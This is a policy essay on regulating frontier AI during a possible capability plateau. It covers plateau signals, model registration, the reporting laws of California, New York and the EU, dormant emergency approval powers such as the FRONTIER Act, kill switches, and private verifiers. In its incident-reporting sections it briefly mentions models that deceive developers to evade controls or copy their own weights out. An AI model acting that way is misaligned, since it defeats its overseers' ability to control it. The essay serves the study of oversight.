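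The first mistake is easy to make because progress is uneven. From April to October 2025, the best score on Epoch's index rose from 147.1 to 150.3, less than half the gain expected from a trend of 14 points a year. It then rose by almost five points in the next two months. Each score is uncertain by about two points either way, so an observer can learn little from a flat half-year.

Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 10% chance that a lasting plateau has begun, and that scores stay flat for six months 90% of the time in a plateau and 20% of the time otherwise. After one flat half-year, the chance of a lasting plateau is only one in three (0.09 ÷ 0.27). A second flat half-year raises it to about 69%, provided the two are independent. The exact results depend on these figures, but if lasting plateaus are rare, most apparent ones will be false alarms.

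Whether a real plateau will last is harder to judge. If rapid progress had a 20% chance of resuming each year, a plateau would have about a 50% chance of ending within three years, the time assumed in the earlier worked example for building a regulator from nothing.

No single measurement settles the matter, so officials would have to look at several.

| Signal | Suggests a plateau if | How it can mislead |
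|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Scores stall on many different kinds of task | Models may have reached the top of the tests |
| Unreleased models | Companies' best internal models are no better than their public ones | Companies decide what to disclose |
| Algorithmic efficiency | New methods stop making better models possible | Developers keep their best methods secret |
| Investment | Companies that could afford more chips stop buying them | Spending follows expectations, which can be wrong for years |

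Investment did not suggest a plateau in 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the total computing power of the TPUs, a type of AI chip, that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters. But companies also kept investing heavily through the scare of 2024 and 2025. They turned out to be right, though their spending alone could not have shown that at the time.

Unreleased models are probably the most informative signal, and the hardest for a government to see. 机器之心 lists three that Anthropic had not released by December 2026. The best of them scored 186.3 on Anthropic's version of the index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. At 14 points a year, that gap is about six months of progress. Another of the three, from September, had already scored 181.8. Anyone watching only public releases would be late to notice both the start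 and the end of a plateau, and being late to notice the end is more dangerous.

The public learned of these models because Kaplan chose to publish their scores. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers three further measures: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and check the numbers. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, thinks the first two measures deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance. The first is the more useful of the two for judging a plateau, because a flat score would be much weaker evidence that progress had ended if AI were doing a rapidly growing share of AI research.

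Safety measures can also cause an apparent plateau. Anthropic said at the end of November that it would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. If all the leading companies did this repeatedly, or a regulator held back their releases, public scores would flatten. A government that relaxed its rules in response would remove the cause of the slowdown. Officials therefore need to know whether companies are trying to advance.

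Companies would also have a reason to appear stuck if that earned them lighter regulation. Kaplan argues against limits based on pretraining loss partly because a developer can make its loss look worse with little harm to its business, since customers do not pay for low loss. A company could look less capable on an index of useful skills only by selling a worse product or lying. For the same reason, any rule that loosens when progress slows should rely on tests of finished models, including unreleased ones.

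### What the sceptics get right

A model's score can rise without the model becoming more dangerous. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, and those three rely heavily on mathematics and programming. These fields suit reinforcement learning because computers can check the answers automatically. The fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts at unusual programming tasks and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. A model that gains five points by getting better at competition mathematics may be no more useful to someone making a biological weapon. Better programming is more likely to increase the danger from hacking, which draws on the same skills.

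Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal units, as a thermometer does. A ten-point gain could be large or small, so scores alone cannot establish that progress is exponential or that it has stalled. It is more useful for a regulator to test whether models can now do something dangerous that they could not do a year ago, although this only detects dangers that someone has thought of and built a test for.

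The sceptics' most important point is that no flat curve can refute the claim that "it might resume", because every plateau is compatible with a breakthrough next year. If that claim were a sufficient reason to keep an approval regime, a government could keep one for ever. Whether an approval rule is worth its burden still depends partly on the probability of a dangerous advance, which should fall as a plateau goes on.

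Supporters of a live rule could answer this by stating in advance what would change their minds. One possible standard is two years in which no model, public or unreleased, gained a new dangerous ability, provided developers were trying to advance and outside evaluators had full access.

A shorter period would have failed in the recent past. Between March 2023 and the end of February 2024, the best score on Epoch's index rose only from 126.2 to 126.5. Epoch calculated these scores later, but a government that had such an index at the time and used a one-year rule would have declared a plateau in March 2024, a month before Epoch's date for the start of the acceleration. A two-year rule would have avoided that mistake, but it would add at least two years of unnecessary licensing to every real plateau, or about $2 billion at the cost assumed in the earlier worked example.

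## What can registration and reporting do without approvals?

A government that can't tell whether AI has reached a plateau can require developers to report the facts it lacks without stopping their work. These rules impose so light a burden that a plateau would add little to the case against them, and if they gave warning early enough, they could do part of the job of a permanent approval rule. However, the American laws of this kind produce most of their information when a company releases a model or after a model has done harm.

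### Hadfield's register of models

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, wants governments to register frontier models before settling on any other rules. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) first proposed the idea a few months after OpenAI released GPT-4. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) explains it more fully.

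The term "legibility" comes from the political scientist James Scott, who described how states mapped land and imposed surnames so that they could tax people. Governments now register companies, cars, medical devices and share offerings for similar reasons. Frontier models are unusually hard for governments to examine because developers keep their most advanced models and methods secret, whereas a researcher can buy a car and take it apart, or read a patent to learn how an invention works. Leading scientists disagree about how dangerous the models are, and officials have no independent way to judge who is right.

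Under Hadfield's plan, a developer would have to tell the government:

- how much computing power and data it used to train the model, and how many parameters (adjustable numbers) the model has
- what kinds of data it used and where they came from
- which tests it has run on the model's behaviour and safety
- what it knows about the model's abilities and risks

The developer would keep the model and the training data, and would not have to run any particular test or meet any standard. The government would treat the filing as confidential. Hadfield thinks the public may deserve some of this information too, but would leave that to separate transparency laws.

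The 2023 proposal set the registration threshold slightly above GPT-4. Hadfield chose that level because officials knew nothing about models beyond it, not because she thought danger began there. By the same logic, registration should require less information during a long plateau in capabilities, because officials would already know what models at that level can do.

Under Hadfield's proposal, it would be illegal to deploy or use an unregistered model. Commercial buyers of AI would have to check that a model is registered, much as employers already have to check that a new recruit may legally work in the country. A developer that failed to register, even one based abroad, would lose its law-abiding customers, and the government would need fewer inspectors. Software could repeat the check each time it sent a request to a model.

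Hadfield and colleagues described the register as a foundation for licensing wherever the public later wanted it, such as for models that manage the power grid. Officials who read the filings would gain expertise and could advise other agencies on what rules to write.

### When does a register become a licence?

A developer in Hadfield's scheme could deploy its model as soon as it had filed, so the scheme counts as registration by the rough test used earlier. But she also wants officials to be able to suspend a model's registration. If one developer disclosed a dangerous ability that others had not tested for, the government could suspend the models concerned, and buyers would have to stop using them. She calls this power to withdraw a model after deployment an "off-switch", and it goes well beyond collecting information.

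The register would become a licence if officials could reject a complete filing because they thought the model unsafe. It could also become one less openly, if a filing counted only once an official accepted it as complete. The office could then block a model by repeatedly asking for more information, much as Chinese regulators can keep a company adjusting and retesting its chatbot. Hadfield's paper calls China's rules registration in one place and licensing in another. A legislature that wanted only a register could make a filing valid on receipt, limit suspensions to listed grounds, and give every suspension an end date and a right of appeal.

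The off-switch would also miss some models. Hadfield would require developers to register a model only if they want to deploy it, so a company could use a powerful one internally without registering it. Suspending a model's registration would not delete weights that people had already downloaded, and she leaves open whether a business running such a model for its own purposes should have to check the register.

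### The laws so far

The table compares a federal rule that never took effect with three existing schemes. None of them requires a developer to get permission. The California entries follow AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI laws, and the New York entries follow the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

| Scheme | Who it covers | What they must supply | Deadline for serious incidents | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
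|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department rule | Companies training a model above 10^26 operations, or planning to within six months; owners of very large computing clusters | Quarterly notice, then answers on security, test results and who holds the weights | None | $10,000 or a year in prison for wilful refusal | Proposed September 2024, since abandoned |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with more duties if revenue exceeds $500m | Public safety framework and model reports; quarterly risk summaries for the state | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1m per violation | In force since January 2026 |
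| New York's RAISE Act | The same as California | The same, plus a registration statement every two years | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1m, then $3m for each later violation; $1,000 a day for failing to register | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations | Safety framework and a report on each model for the European AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, under the AI Act | Voluntary; the Act behind it has been enforceable since August 2026 |

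The Commerce Department based its rule on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for securing military supplies, and some conservatives objected that the law did not authorize it. The rule lost its basis when President Trump revoked the Biden order behind it. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed a replacement in June 2026. Under his bill, as described in PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), developers would report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days. The department would pass the worst cases to congressional leaders within 48 hours. Congress had not passed the bill by December.

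The EU's code gives companies one way to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused and must show compliance another way. Winter and Bullock note that the code requires much more detail than the state laws, although companies do not have to send all of it to the AI Office.

Illinois will have a similar law, SB 315, from the start of 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). It mainly adds a yearly independent audit of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

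New York's law comes closest to a register. Under its registration section, New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current statement on file. This differs from licensing because the section gives officials no power to refuse a statement. A company that ignored the requirement for a year would owe $365,000 plus its unpaid fees, very little for a company with revenue above $500 million.

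The statement also contains much less than Hadfield wants. A company must list its names, addresses, main owners and three people whom officials can contact, but it does not have to describe any of its models. That could change without a new statute, because the office that runs the register decides what companies must put on the form. *Rulemaking authority* (New York State Senate, 2026) also allows the office to consider further reporting duties if they would help safety and transparency. California's officials can recommend changes to the definitions in SB 53, but only the legislature can make them.

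### What companies can leave out

Under SB 53, a developer might not have to report the theft of even a very dangerous model's weights. The law counts theft of weights or loss of control over a model as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law defines that as a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. If an incident has caused no injury and no damage from such a risk, the developer must report it only if a model deceived the developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

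California's definition of a reportable incident was broader at first. Late amendments narrowed several categories to incidents that cause actual harm and cut the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. New York copied the narrower definition. The EU's code is better on this point because it gives companies five days to report a serious security breach, including one in which a model copies its own weights out of the company's systems.

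Even with a lower compute threshold, OpenAI would probably have had no duty to tell California about the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, unless its models had used deception to escape. Regulators most need to hear about near misses like this one, because these reveal problems before anyone dies.

Companies also decide how much to promise in their safety frameworks. An analysis for the California State Assembly notes that SB 53 sets no specific standards for these documents. A company must explain "whether and how" it manages catastrophic risks and can face a penalty for breaking its own commitments, so vague commitments are safer for it than precise ones. It may also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

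Outsiders can still check a developer's conduct against its published framework, though unclear wording can leave room for dispute. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its published framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also work independently for long periods.

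SB 53 lets developers redact parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must say what kind of information they removed and keep the full version for five years, but the law does not require them to show it to officials routinely.

The state fines are too small to worry a leading developer. At its August rate of revenue, Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes. The maximum European fine, 3% of annual revenue, would cost it almost $2 billion. In both states, the fines for missing reports also apply only to large developers. A well-funded start-up with no sales must still report a critical incident, but neither law sets a fine if it fails to do so.

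### How much work is it?

Winter and Bullock describe the total burden of the abandoned federal reporting rule as about five companies each sending the Commerce Department one email every few months. They add that no affected company objected to the basic idea when the department asked for comments, though OpenAI and Anthropic wanted changes to what they had to report and how often.

The department's own estimate was higher, at around 5,000 hours a year in total. It said in its notice that no more than 15 companies met the thresholds for models or computing clusters. The work would take each of 15 companies about 333 hours, or two months of one person's time. At $150 an hour, each company would spend about $50,000 a year. "One email" is an exaggeration, because someone has to collect the test results and lawyers have to check them. But the conclusion holds, because $50,000 is one two-hundredth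 of the $10 million assumed earlier for seeking approval, and companies don't have to wait for permission.

Both figures assume that the company would have run the tests anyway. If officials began asking for results from tests the company had not planned, the cost could rise towards that of an approval application.

Complying with a second state's law costs much less than complying with the first. California and New York require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. Their deadlines for reporting incidents differ, so a company that operates in both states will in practice follow New York's 72-hour deadline. New York also divides the cost of its oversight among the large developers. If oversight cost $10 million a year and ten companies split it equally, each would pay $1 million,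 far more than the paperwork costs.

Detailed filings also create a security risk, because a government office that holds every leading developer's test results and security arrangements is an obvious target for spies. Winter and Bullock think states generally lack the means to protect such material, and would have companies send it to the federal government instead. No federal law currently requires companies to do so.

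### What would officials have learned?

Only one of the documents that SB 53 requires is likely to give officials information about a model before its release. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, either every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" they choose. In New York, the state's office has to agree to a different schedule. A company can wait until it releases a new model to publish the transparency report on it.

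The internal summaries could be very useful, because a company's best unreleased model can be about six months ahead of its public ones. But the summaries cover risks and do not have to include capability scores. A company that has made no assessment has nothing to summarise, and even a diligent company may condense a long study into a few paragraphs.

SB 53 had been in force for three months when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026. If an early summary covered the model, California may have known about its hacking abilities before the public did. Outsiders cannot find out, because the summaries and incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The law explicitly allows California to share incident reports with the federal government, but does not explicitly allow it to share the internal summaries.

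The federal rule would probably have given more warning. A company planning to train a model above the threshold would have had to notify the Commerce Department up to six months ahead, and then report its test results. But the department would have heard about Mythos only if training it took more than 10^26 operations, which Anthropic has not confirmed. Quarterly reporting is also slow, because a discovery made at a random point in the quarter would go unreported for about six weeks on average, longer than the whole Fable dispute lasted.

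In that dispute, the important information reached the government informally. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* notes that Amazon took its discovery to administration officials who had not been involved in the earlier safety evaluations. None of the American laws would have changed this. Amazon's technique had caused no harm, so it was not a critical safety incident, and the duty to report falls on the developer anyway. A federal reporting office that accepted warnings about broken safeguards from anyone could have sent Amazon's findings directly to the people who had tested Fable. They might then have reached their eventual view before the shutdown instead of after it.

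Reporting also requires people to review the filings. New York's AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September 2026, Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. A new research centre at Binghamton University is to help review companies' safety frameworks, drawing on more than 80 researchers from across the state, according to 張 (2026) in *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查*.

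States could also pool the reports they receive. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests sending confidential reports through a secure platform that state financial regulators already use. New York put its AI office inside its financial regulator, and the RAISE Act lets that office share reports with other government bodies.

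There are few results to judge so far. California's first public summary of incidents is due on 1 January 2027 and will contain only anonymous totals, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York opened its registration website on 10 November 2026. A week later, the state's attorney general announced an enforcement unit that was still recruiting (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)). New York's first annual report is due in 2028. In Europe, the AI Office has sent requests for information but is at an early stage of enforcement.

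### Checking what companies report

A filing contains only what a company chose to write down. Employees can tell officials what the company left out, and a company is less likely to mislead a regulator if any of several hundred engineers could safely expose it.

SB 53 protects employees who warn the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous complaints, tell the person who complained each month what they have done about it, and share complaints with their directors every quarter.

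These protections are strong, but they cover only the very few employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed that a colleague had faked a test result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct and might not help if the company had broken no law. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section of its own. Since August 2026, EU law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, but it also generally excludes reports of dangers that don't involve breaking a rule.

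Winter and Bullock support a bill by Senator Chuck Grassley that would fill this gap across the United States by protecting disclosures of substantial and specific dangers, even when no law was broken. They concede that companies might have to defend a few more baseless lawsuits from former employees. That burden seems small, and the protection costs almost nothing in years when nobody uses it, so it suits a plateau well.

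Whistleblowing works only if somebody happens to notice a problem and is willing to risk a career over it, whereas auditors look for problems on a schedule. Winter and Bullock want auditors to assess whether a company's safety policies are good enough and whether the company follows them. The second question is much easier because an auditor can compare the company's records with its promises, while the first requires a standard that does not yet exist. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but does not require them to use any.

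Illinois's annual audits should catch a company that ignores its own framework, but they are less suited to catching a dangerous model. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November, so a model could be released and superseded between audits. An auditor who found a serious fault would also have to persuade someone else to act on it.

### What use is a warning?

The main objection to all these laws is that disclosure alone does not stop a dangerous release. A company could register on time, publish an honest report that its new model helps people make biological weapons, and release it the same day. SB 53 would penalise the company for lying about the danger or breaking its own framework, but would not let officials delay the release. At a New York City Council hearing in October, according to 張, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google would not promise to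 voluntarily hold back models that had not passed an independent safety test.

Supporters can reply that a warning helps people other than regulators. If a model is about to make hacking much easier, software companies can fix their products first, and banks and hospitals can install the fixes. A warning about biological weapons is less useful to potential victims, because people can't be protected from a disease the way software can be fixed.

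A warning also gives officials time to prepare. In the earlier worked example, keeping an approval rule permanently in force cost $1 billion a year and saved about $100 million by removing a three-month delay. Three months' notice of the dangerous model would save the same amount, because officials could have the rule ready when the model arrived. A reporting requirement on the scale of the federal rule would cost companies about $750,000. Even with another $20 million for people to read the reports, the total would be about $21 million, far less than the saving. If a plateau cut the yearly chance of such a model from 2% to 0.5%, the saving would fall to $25 million, still slightly more than the cost.

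Three months' notice is optimistic, though. Before training, a developer can give plenty of notice but doesn't know what the model will be able to do. By the time the developer has test results, release may be only weeks away. One month's notice would save a third as much, or about $8 million a year in a plateau. The staff who read the reports would then need other work to justify part of their salaries, such as testing models for the rest of the government.

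The calculation also assumes officials already have a rule they can bring into force. If Congress first had to pass a law, three months' notice would cut a two-year delay by only an eighth.

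## Can approval powers be held in reserve until a trigger is met?

Early warning saves time only if officials already have a rule they can bring into force. A legislature can pass an approval power in advance and keep it dormant until a stated event occurs, which avoids making every developer apply for a licence in the meantime. AI companies already write their safety frameworks in this if-then form, promising, for example, to add certain safeguards if a model becomes good enough at hacking. An if-then law would apply the same condition to every developer and let someone outside the company decide when a model has met it.

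### The parts of an if-then rule

The most detailed example in Congress is the emergency power in the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July. The table lists the choices that any if-then law involves and the option this bill uses for each.

| Part | Question for the legislature | The FRONTIER Act's emergency power |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What has to happen? | A present or impending risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1bn of damage, in one incident |
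| Declaration | Who decides that it has happened? | The Commerce Secretary, after consulting a new under secretary for AI security |
| Evidence | What must that person show? | A preliminary determination for a provisional order; written facts and reasons for a final one |
| Power released | What can officials then do? | Suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, wholly or in part |
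| Time limit | How long does it last? | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 days for a final one, renewable on a new finding |
| Appeal | Who can overturn it? | A hearing inside the department, then a federal court once the order is final |
| Expiry | When does the dormant power itself end? | No end date |

A developer has ten days to ask for a hearing on a provisional order, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. If both sides use all their time, the Secretary has five days left to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. The Secretary cannot issue a second provisional order on the same facts.

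This emergency power lets officials stop a model they have named. A dormant approval rule, once triggered, would cover every model with the same ability. The difference matters when several developers reach a dangerous ability at about the same time, as two did in June 2026. Officials using emergency orders have to find each model and justify each order separately, while an approval rule would require the developers to apply for approval.

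### A plateau, then a jump

Suppose Congress passes a dormant approval law in 2027. The trigger is a model that can break into at least 10 of 20 simulated company networks without human help. Developers must run this test on their best internal models every quarter and after each large training run. If a model reaches this threshold, its developer may not release it for 30 days while a public testing institute repeats the test. If the institute confirms the result, then for the next 180 days every model that reaches the threshold needs approval before release. The law lapses after six years unless Congress renews it.

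AI progress then plateaus. For four years, the best score rises only from two networks to four, and nobody has to ask permission. The government still pays for testers, and developers pay to run the tests. But if a permanent approval rule would have cost developers and customers $1 billion a year, as in the earlier worked example, they have saved most of $4 billion.

In the fifth year, a new training method takes one company's unreleased model to 13 networks.

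- **Day 0.** The company sees the result, and the ban on release begins.
- **Day 17.** The institute repeats the test with more computing power, gets 14, and declares that the model has met the trigger.
- **Day 18.** Other developers check their own models. Those that score four or five stay on sale without approval.
- **Day 40.** The company shows that its safeguards reduce the score to one for ordinary customers. The institute approves that version and limits the unrestricted one to companies that defend networks.
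- **Day 197.** The approval rule goes dormant again unless the institute makes a fresh finding.

This works because the company tests honestly, keeps the model on its own servers and happens to make its breakthrough in a field that the test covers. If a thief copies the weights on day 2, the ban on release achieves nothing. If the new ability is in biology, it doesn't trigger the rule. If the breakthrough comes in the seventh year, Congress may already have let the law lapse because it had seemed useless for six years.

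### What was before Congress in December 2026

None of the federal proposals had become law by 5 December 2026, and developers were still working under the unpublished arrangement that Conner calls de facto licensing. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January will lapse, and Democrats will then take control of both chambers. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes Steven Cohen of Columbia University, who expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation, and Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan, who thinks some Republicans may now cooperate.

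Obernolte took the FRONTIER Act from a broader bill, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pushing for a September committee vote and for new language on containing models during tests (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

The bill would put two unusual restraints on the emergency power. First, an order must state what would end it and, where a fix is possible, describe the fix. The Secretary must lift the order once the company meets those conditions. Second, this power would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue to stop any other attempt.

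That second restraint has gaps. An official could cite a different reason, such as foreign access to the model, as the Commerce Department in effect did when it used export controls in June. The bill also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold officials may raise but not lower. This definition seems to exclude most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026. The Secretary would have no emergency power over those models, and the older powers would remain available.

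The July bill has no milder power for faults that are serious but not catastrophic. Revisions from Representative Lori Trahan, who supports the bill, would add corrective orders to the November version. A corrective order would have suited the Fable 5 case much better than a shutdown.

The bill would also stop states from imposing their own requirements for transparency, audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the Great American AI Act the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but thought its override of state laws meant it would do more harm than good. Such an override is especially risky in a law that relies on a reserve power, because the states could do little to fill the gap if a Commerce Secretary chose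 never to use that power.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and were still asking for comments on the text. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), they promise safety frameworks, incident reporting, outside checks and "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The act would let states pass stricter laws.

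Ted Lieu's July bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency shutdowns and would require developers of the most powerful models to maintain a working "kill switch". The department's cybersecurity agency would define in advance which companies, models and incidents qualify. Roll Call reports penalties of up to $2 million a day for lacking a switch and $20 million a day for ignoring an order. The larger fine is about 11% of Anthropic's daily revenue in August, so it might not be enough on its own to make a leading company comply. The FRONTIER Act's fine is half as large, but its court injunctions and prison terms of up to ten years should be more effective.

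Senator Mark Warner's bill would give the government access to a model 45 days before release. This is closer to a regular waiting period than a reserve power, and its burden would continue through a plateau. For the start-up in the earlier example, a 45-day delay would cost about $5 million in capital, a quarter of what a six-month delay would cost. The bill would give officials time to use an emergency power if they had one, but access alone would not let them block a release.

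In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. According to Stan, the government could block certain unsafe models, and the company could then challenge the decision in federal court. The senators had not yet published a text.

**Anthropic's draft.** On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under it, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, so the model would stay on the market while the court decided. Under the Senate plan, the company would have to go to court to challenge a block, and the model would stay off the market during the case unless the judge suspended the block.

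Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. It also seems weaker than Anthropic's June proposal. *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, in The Decoder, reported that Anthropic wanted officials to have authority to block risky models and thought Congress should override state laws only with something at least as strict. After the leak, Anthropic said it would rewrite the draft's wording on state laws.

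### Amodei's five principles

Dario Amodei's position has changed quickly. In June he wrote that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had so far concentrated on measures to "preserve optionality" and "tee up a fast reaction in the future". By then he also wanted compulsory testing and thought more aggressive rules might be necessary later if AI became more of a threat, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Five months later he proposed some of those rules. His if-then approach had no stated trigger, so nobody could have said beforehand what would lead him to propose them.

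As Stanton summarises them, the principles he published on 30 November are:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or begin using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test every frontier model. Officials can block its release, training or internal use through a "well-defined administrative process".
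3. Outside evaluators work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A speed limit prevents AI from improving itself without human involvement. One version is a waiting period before a much stronger model can help build the next one.
5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

Amodei still rejects a pause as both infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

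His waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days is the part of the plan that best suits a plateau, because it applies only to a model with "significantly greater capabilities" and would impose no delay in years when no such model appeared. The assessments, tests and resident evaluators would continue regardless, so the plan as a whole is closer to a standing approval regime than to a reserve power.

A 60-day waiting period would not slow AI research by much. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested two waiting periods in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37, because researchers kept working with the best AI already in use, which was only slightly worse than the new one. The exact figures depend on a speculative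 model, but the reason for the small effect seems sound.

Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait and might lengthen it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI began improving itself, in which case the waits would total 12 weeks.

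A wait can be useful even if it barely slows anyone down, provided officials use the time. Sixty days is longer than the FRONTIER Act allows for a provisional order and a hearing, so a regulator could examine a model and decide about it before the model helped build a successor. Fourteen days is probably enough to repeat a few tests. Companies could avoid the wait by splitting one large advance into several smaller ones, unless the law compared each model with the best one from, say, a year earlier.

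### The proposals compared

Among the bills, an older one that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2025 comes closest to a general approval rule. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would require developers above a compute threshold to submit their models to the Energy Department for testing before selling them (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). It presents this partly as a way to gather evidence for later laws. The last row of the table describes a full approval rule that stays in force permanently.

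| Proposal | Burden while idle | Speed once triggered | Who decides | Check against abuse | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Reports and audits; constant outside assessment of the largest developers | Immediate, by provisional order | Commerce Secretary | Hearing decided within 40 days; court review of final orders | Introduced in July; revisions in November |
| SAFE AI Act | Frameworks, reports and outside checks | Emergency authority | Federal government | Sponsors promise due process | Outline only |
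| Lieu bill | Maintaining a kill switch | Immediate shutdown order | Homeland Security | Coverage defined in advance | Introduced in July |
| Warner bill | 45 days' access before each covered release | Problems may emerge before release | The developer, unless another law lets officials block the model | Access alone gives officials little to abuse | Not law |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluation by unlicensed evaluators | As fast as a court | A judge | Government must prove its case first | Leaked in October |
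| Amodei's principles | Assessments, tests and resident evaluators | Fast, with evaluators already inside | Federal government | Defined administrative process | Principles, without legal text |
| Permanent approval rule | Every covered release waits | No delay; the rule already applies | The regulator | Depends on deadlines and appeals | Not in force |

The FRONTIER Act is the best developed of the reserve powers, but its protection against political misuse is weaker than it looks. The Secretary must consult the under secretary but can ignore the advice, and also chooses the hearing officer. A final order must apply any methods the department has published for assessing the risk, but a Secretary could avoid that constraint by publishing none. Courts cannot review a provisional order until a final one follows, except on constitutional claims. Fable 5 was off the market for 19 days, so a similar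 shutdown could begin and end without a judge considering the evidence.

### Can private verifiers do the work?

In 2019 Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. The government would set an outcome, such as a maximum level of risk, and license private regulators that could show they had a way to achieve it. Each developer would have to hire one of them. The private regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that failed.

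The FRONTIER Act contains a version of this. Only developers with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would need a private verifier, which the Act calls an independent verification organisation. To get a licence, a verifier would submit its proposed tests and methods and show that it is independent of the AI industry. It would then have continuing access to its client's records. If it found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

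Under this arrangement, verifiers would have paying clients every year, even during a plateau, so they would be less likely than an idle agency to decay. They would also already know the models when an emergency came.

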